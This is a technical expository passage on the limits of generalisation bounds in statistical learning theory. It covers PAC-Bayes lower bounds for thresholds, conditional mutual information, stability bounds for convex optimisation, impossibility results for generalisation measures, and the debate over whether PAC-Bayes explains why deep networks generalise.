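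Their theorem concerns thresholds on the inputs 1, …, N. Take any n and N above 1, any γ between 0 and 1, and any algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior ρ. There is a realisable distribution such that, for every prior π, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either

KL(ρ‖π) = Ω̃( (γ²/n²) log(Φ/n) )

or

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] > 1/2 − γ − n/Φ,

where Φ = log^(n)(N) / (10n/γ)^(3n).

Here log^(n) is the logarithm applied n times, and Ω̃ denotes a lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. For fixed n and γ, Φ grows without limit as N grows. So with thresholds on all the natural numbers, for every algorithm, n and number B, there is a realisable distribution such that, for every prior, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds B or the risk exceeds 1/4. The prior may depend on the distribution, but not on the sample.

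An example from Catoni shows part of the difficulty. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the prior on the threshold is uniform. The training inputs divide this range into intervals, and all thresholds in one interval classify the training data identically. If the posterior is uniform over an interval of length L, its divergence from the prior is log(1/L). With 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random, the interval around the true threshold has length about 1/5,000, so the divergence is about 8.5. If all the inputs lie within a range of width e^(−1000), the divergence is above 1,000.

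A prior concentrated on that narrow range would solve this version of the problem, and the theorem allows such a prior, so Livni and Moran needed a stronger argument. They used Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that every sufficiently large structure must contain. For any learner, a large enough set of inputs has a big subset on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the training inputs and their labels. They draw the inputs uniformly from this subset. A successful learner must predict −1 with high probability well below the true threshold and +1 well above it. The probability has to jump somewhere in between, and it can jump only at a training input, so moving that input moves the jump. The posterior therefore reveals where one training example lies among a vast number of possible positions, and no single prior can be close to all the resulting posteriors.

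No distribution is hard for every learner, so the hard distribution has to depend on the learner. If the distribution of inputs is known, about 1/δ thresholds approximate all the others to within δ. A learner restricted to these thresholds, with a uniform prior on them, has a divergence of order log(1/δ).

The theorem also requires an enormous domain, because of the n-fold logarithm. Thresholds stored as 64-bit numbers have at most 2⁶⁴ values, so a uniform prior gives a divergence of at most 44.4. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, the Seeger–Maurer certificate is about 0.005. The theorem therefore limits what PAC-Bayes bounds can prove about an infinite class, but matters little for actual computations with a single threshold.

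Reviewers objected that Livni and Moran had used a loose PAC-Bayes bound. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* records the reply that Seeger's bound can fail too. The reply is right because the theorem shows that the divergence itself is large, which affects every bound that increases with it.

Later work connected the result to the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner that predicts labels one at a time. For thresholds, the adversary can use binary search. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) proves that thresholds on N points have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimension log₂(N + 1), rounded down, which is 19 for a million points. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) shows that a class has finite Littlestone dimension if it has a learner whose posterior stays suitably close in KL divergence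 to a distribution-dependent prior, whereas learnability of a binary class requires only a finite VC dimension.

### How other priors and conditional information help

The theorem does not cover priors trained on part of the sample. Such priors can use information that a fixed prior lacks about roughly where the inputs lie. With 10,000 examples, a learner can use the first 5,000 inputs to define 5,001 candidate thresholds, one for each gap between them and one beyond each end, and put a uniform prior on the candidates. The divergence is at most log 5,001 ≈ 8.5 for any domain. If the chosen threshold makes one error on the remaining 5,000 examples, the certificate is about 0.004.

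Conditional mutual information achieves something similar without a split. Because it is conditional on all n pairs of examples, their positions are already known, and the size of the domain no longer matters. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, studied support vector machines, which place a linear boundary as far as possible from the training inputs of both classes. In d dimensions, with realisable labels and n > d/2, the conditional information is at most 2(d + 1) log 2, so

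expected risk ≤ 2(d + 1)/n.

For one-dimensional thresholds, d = 1. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0004, even though ordinary mutual information can be arbitrarily large for this problem.

This approach also has limits. For some classes of finite VC dimension, no learner that outputs members of the class has conditional information bounded by any function of that dimension. The guarantee is also for expected risk. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that using Markov's inequality to convert it into a high-confidence guarantee cannot give optimal sample sizes.

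### Convex optimisation in many dimensions

For thresholds, the divergence can grow with the size of the domain. In convex optimisation, it can also grow with the number of parameters, even when learning does not become harder. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, considered parameter vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions, with losses that are convex and 1-Lipschitz in the parameters. In this setting, stochastic gradient descent and regularised empirical risk minimisation have expected excess risk of order 1/√n for every d.

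Let n(δ) be the number of examples with which an algorithm guarantees expected excess risk at most δ, for some δ below 1/54. Livni proved that some distribution and loss force the mutual information between output and sample to be at least

Ω̃( d / (δ⁵ n(δ)⁶) ).

Small excess risk is an essential requirement because an algorithm that ignores its data has no expected generalisation gap but learns nothing. Its output carries no information about the data. Adding noise to the output has a similar drawback, because noise that hides enough information also makes the predictor perform poorly.

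The lower bound is weak for algorithms with the ordinary 1/√n rate. With δ = 1/√n, the resulting information bound exceeds the true rate only when d is above about n^3.5, which is 10¹⁴ for 10,000 examples. A result for the loss ‖θ − z‖² is more telling. Each example z is a vector with coordinates ±1/√d, and the best θ is the mean of z, which a learner can estimate with the sample mean. For any algorithm that minimises the empirical risk to within order 1/n, there is a distribution for which the information bound on the gap is at least of order √d/n. The excess risk is only of order 1/n, up to logarithms. With d = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the information bound is 0.1 and the excess risk is 0.0001. A uniform bound over the whole class, of order 1/√n, gives 0.01, which is also smaller than the information bound.

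The sample mean carries so much information because each training example leaves a detectable trace in it. If the coordinates are fair coin flips, the inner product of the sample mean with an example is larger by 1/n when the mean includes that example, while chance variation is about 1/√(nd). In the case above these are 0.0001 and 0.00001, so someone with the mean can easily recognise the training examples. Livni's proof builds on attacks of this kind from privacy research. For any prior fixed before the sample, the expected KL divergence is at least the mutual information, so the result also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds in expectation. Haghifam and co-authors later found limitations for conditional information too, in their analysis of gradient descent, so it is not a complete remedy.

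Algorithmic stability works much better here, because replacing one example barely moves a mean of 10,000. For losses that are L-Lipschitz and strongly convex with constant μ, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved in 2026 that with probability at least 1 − ε the empirical risk minimiser has excess risk at most a constant times

L² log(1/ε) / (μn).

These guarantees do not depend on the dimension or require a smooth loss, and they also cover learners that stop before reaching the minimum. For example, a weighted subgradient method has excess risk of order (L²/μ)(log(1/ε)/n + 1/√T) after T steps, so the optimisation error matches the statistical error after about n² steps.

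The original high-probability stability bound on the gap, by Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff in 2002, contained a term of order γ√(n log(1/ε)) for a γ-stable algorithm. When γ = 1/√n, that term does not shrink as the sample grows. The new bound replaces it with γ log(1/ε).

Uniform stability does not help with thresholds, however. If the label of one training input changes, any deterministic learner that fits its data must change its prediction on that input, so γ = 1 under the 0-1 loss.

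### Estimating the gap in overparameterised models

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether any formula could estimate risk accurately for all learning algorithms and all realisable distributions. They proved that if a class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, every estimate based on the sample and the chosen hypothesis can be wrong by at least 1/8, up to a vanishing term. Errors this large occur for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in their analysis.

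A simplified argument shows why. Given any valid upper bound on the risk, a learner can pick the hypothesis with the smallest bound among those that fit the training data. With so few examples, the labels of most inputs remain undetermined, so on some distributions the chosen hypothesis has a high risk, and its bound must be at least as high as that risk. The true labelling rule also fits the data, so its bound is at least as high as that of the chosen hypothesis, although its risk is zero. The bound is therefore loose for any algorithm that returns the true rule.

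Bounds that also use a description of the algorithm face a trade-off between how well the algorithm learns and how accurately its risk can be estimated. Parity functions, which output whether the number of ones in some fixed set of input bits is odd, are an example. In the overparameterised setting, if an algorithm learns a suitable subset of these functions, no formula can estimate its risk to within 1/4 on all distributions. For a similar problem with 11 labels, the figure is 0.45. This second result applies to stability bounds, which succeed in convex optimisation only because of assumptions about the loss.

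Both theorems allow a bound to be tight for a particular algorithm on a particular distribution, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for such bounds. The theorems also don't affect test sets, which use additional data, or certificates with trained priors, which work in much the same way.

### Explanation or certification

Researchers disagree about whether PAC-Bayes bounds explain why large networks generalise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argued that PAC-Bayes and older bounds for countable classes already describe overparameterisation and benign overfitting. The explanation relies on a "soft inductive bias", which means allowing a very flexible class but preferring some of its members. In one of Wilson's examples, a degree-150 polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise.

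For a single hypothesis and losses between 0 and 1, Wilson's bound is

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( ( log(1/π(θ)) + log(1/ε) )/(2n) ).

If the prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, log(1/π(θ)) is at most b log 2 + 2 log b, where b is the size in bits of a file that stores the trained model. The number of parameters does not matter if the file is small. The compression must be drastic, though, because with 60,000 examples even a one-kilobyte file puts the bound 0.215 above the training error. Larger datasets allow larger files, and Wilson cites non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

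These bounds penalise a hypothesis that has fitted noise, though Wilson is right that they do not penalise a class merely because it could. Suppose a network fits binary training labels of which 20% were flipped at random. Its description must on average contain at least as much information as the flips, which is 0.50 nats per example. The bound on the true risk is then at least √(0.50/2) = 0.50, however large n is. Even the sharper Seeger–Maurer form gives 0.39. If the overfitting is benign, the true risk is close to 0.2, which neither bound can establish.

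Picard-Weibel and colleagues, also in 2025, took the opposite view. They point out that a prior can give good certificates on real labels and poor ones on random labels only if it already favours good predictors of the real labels. Standard random weights do not provide such a prior for very deep networks. As infinitely wide networks get deeper, their outputs under this prior stop depending on the input. Both sides cite the bounds of Lotfi and co-authors for compressible networks. Wilson counts them as a success for PAC-Bayes theory, while Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute the success to compression.

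Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) argue that theory can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both. A small class keeps the generalisation gap small but may contain no good hypothesis. A universal class with a soft preference always contains one, but the learner may still overfit if the preference does not suit the problem. They support this with a counting argument. Among all functions with k possible labels that agree with the training data, exactly 1/k assign each label to a given new input. Past experience with other problems does not help, because generalising from those problems to a new one is itself a learning problem.

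Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Length here is relative to the information the learner already has. A rival can then beat this method only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data. The method cannot be computed and its guarantee covers only log loss, so it describes an ideal standard for prediction and provides no certificates.

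Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of "explain". Gastpar and colleagues describe a test on held-out data as a measurement after the fact, and contrast it with a theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave across a wide range of conditions. By that standard, certificates with trained priors are closer to measurements, while Lotfi's bounds are closer to a theory because they connect low risk to a property of the trained network that researchers can measure without test data. Lotfi's bounds still do not explain why training on real data produces networks that are both accurate and compressible.
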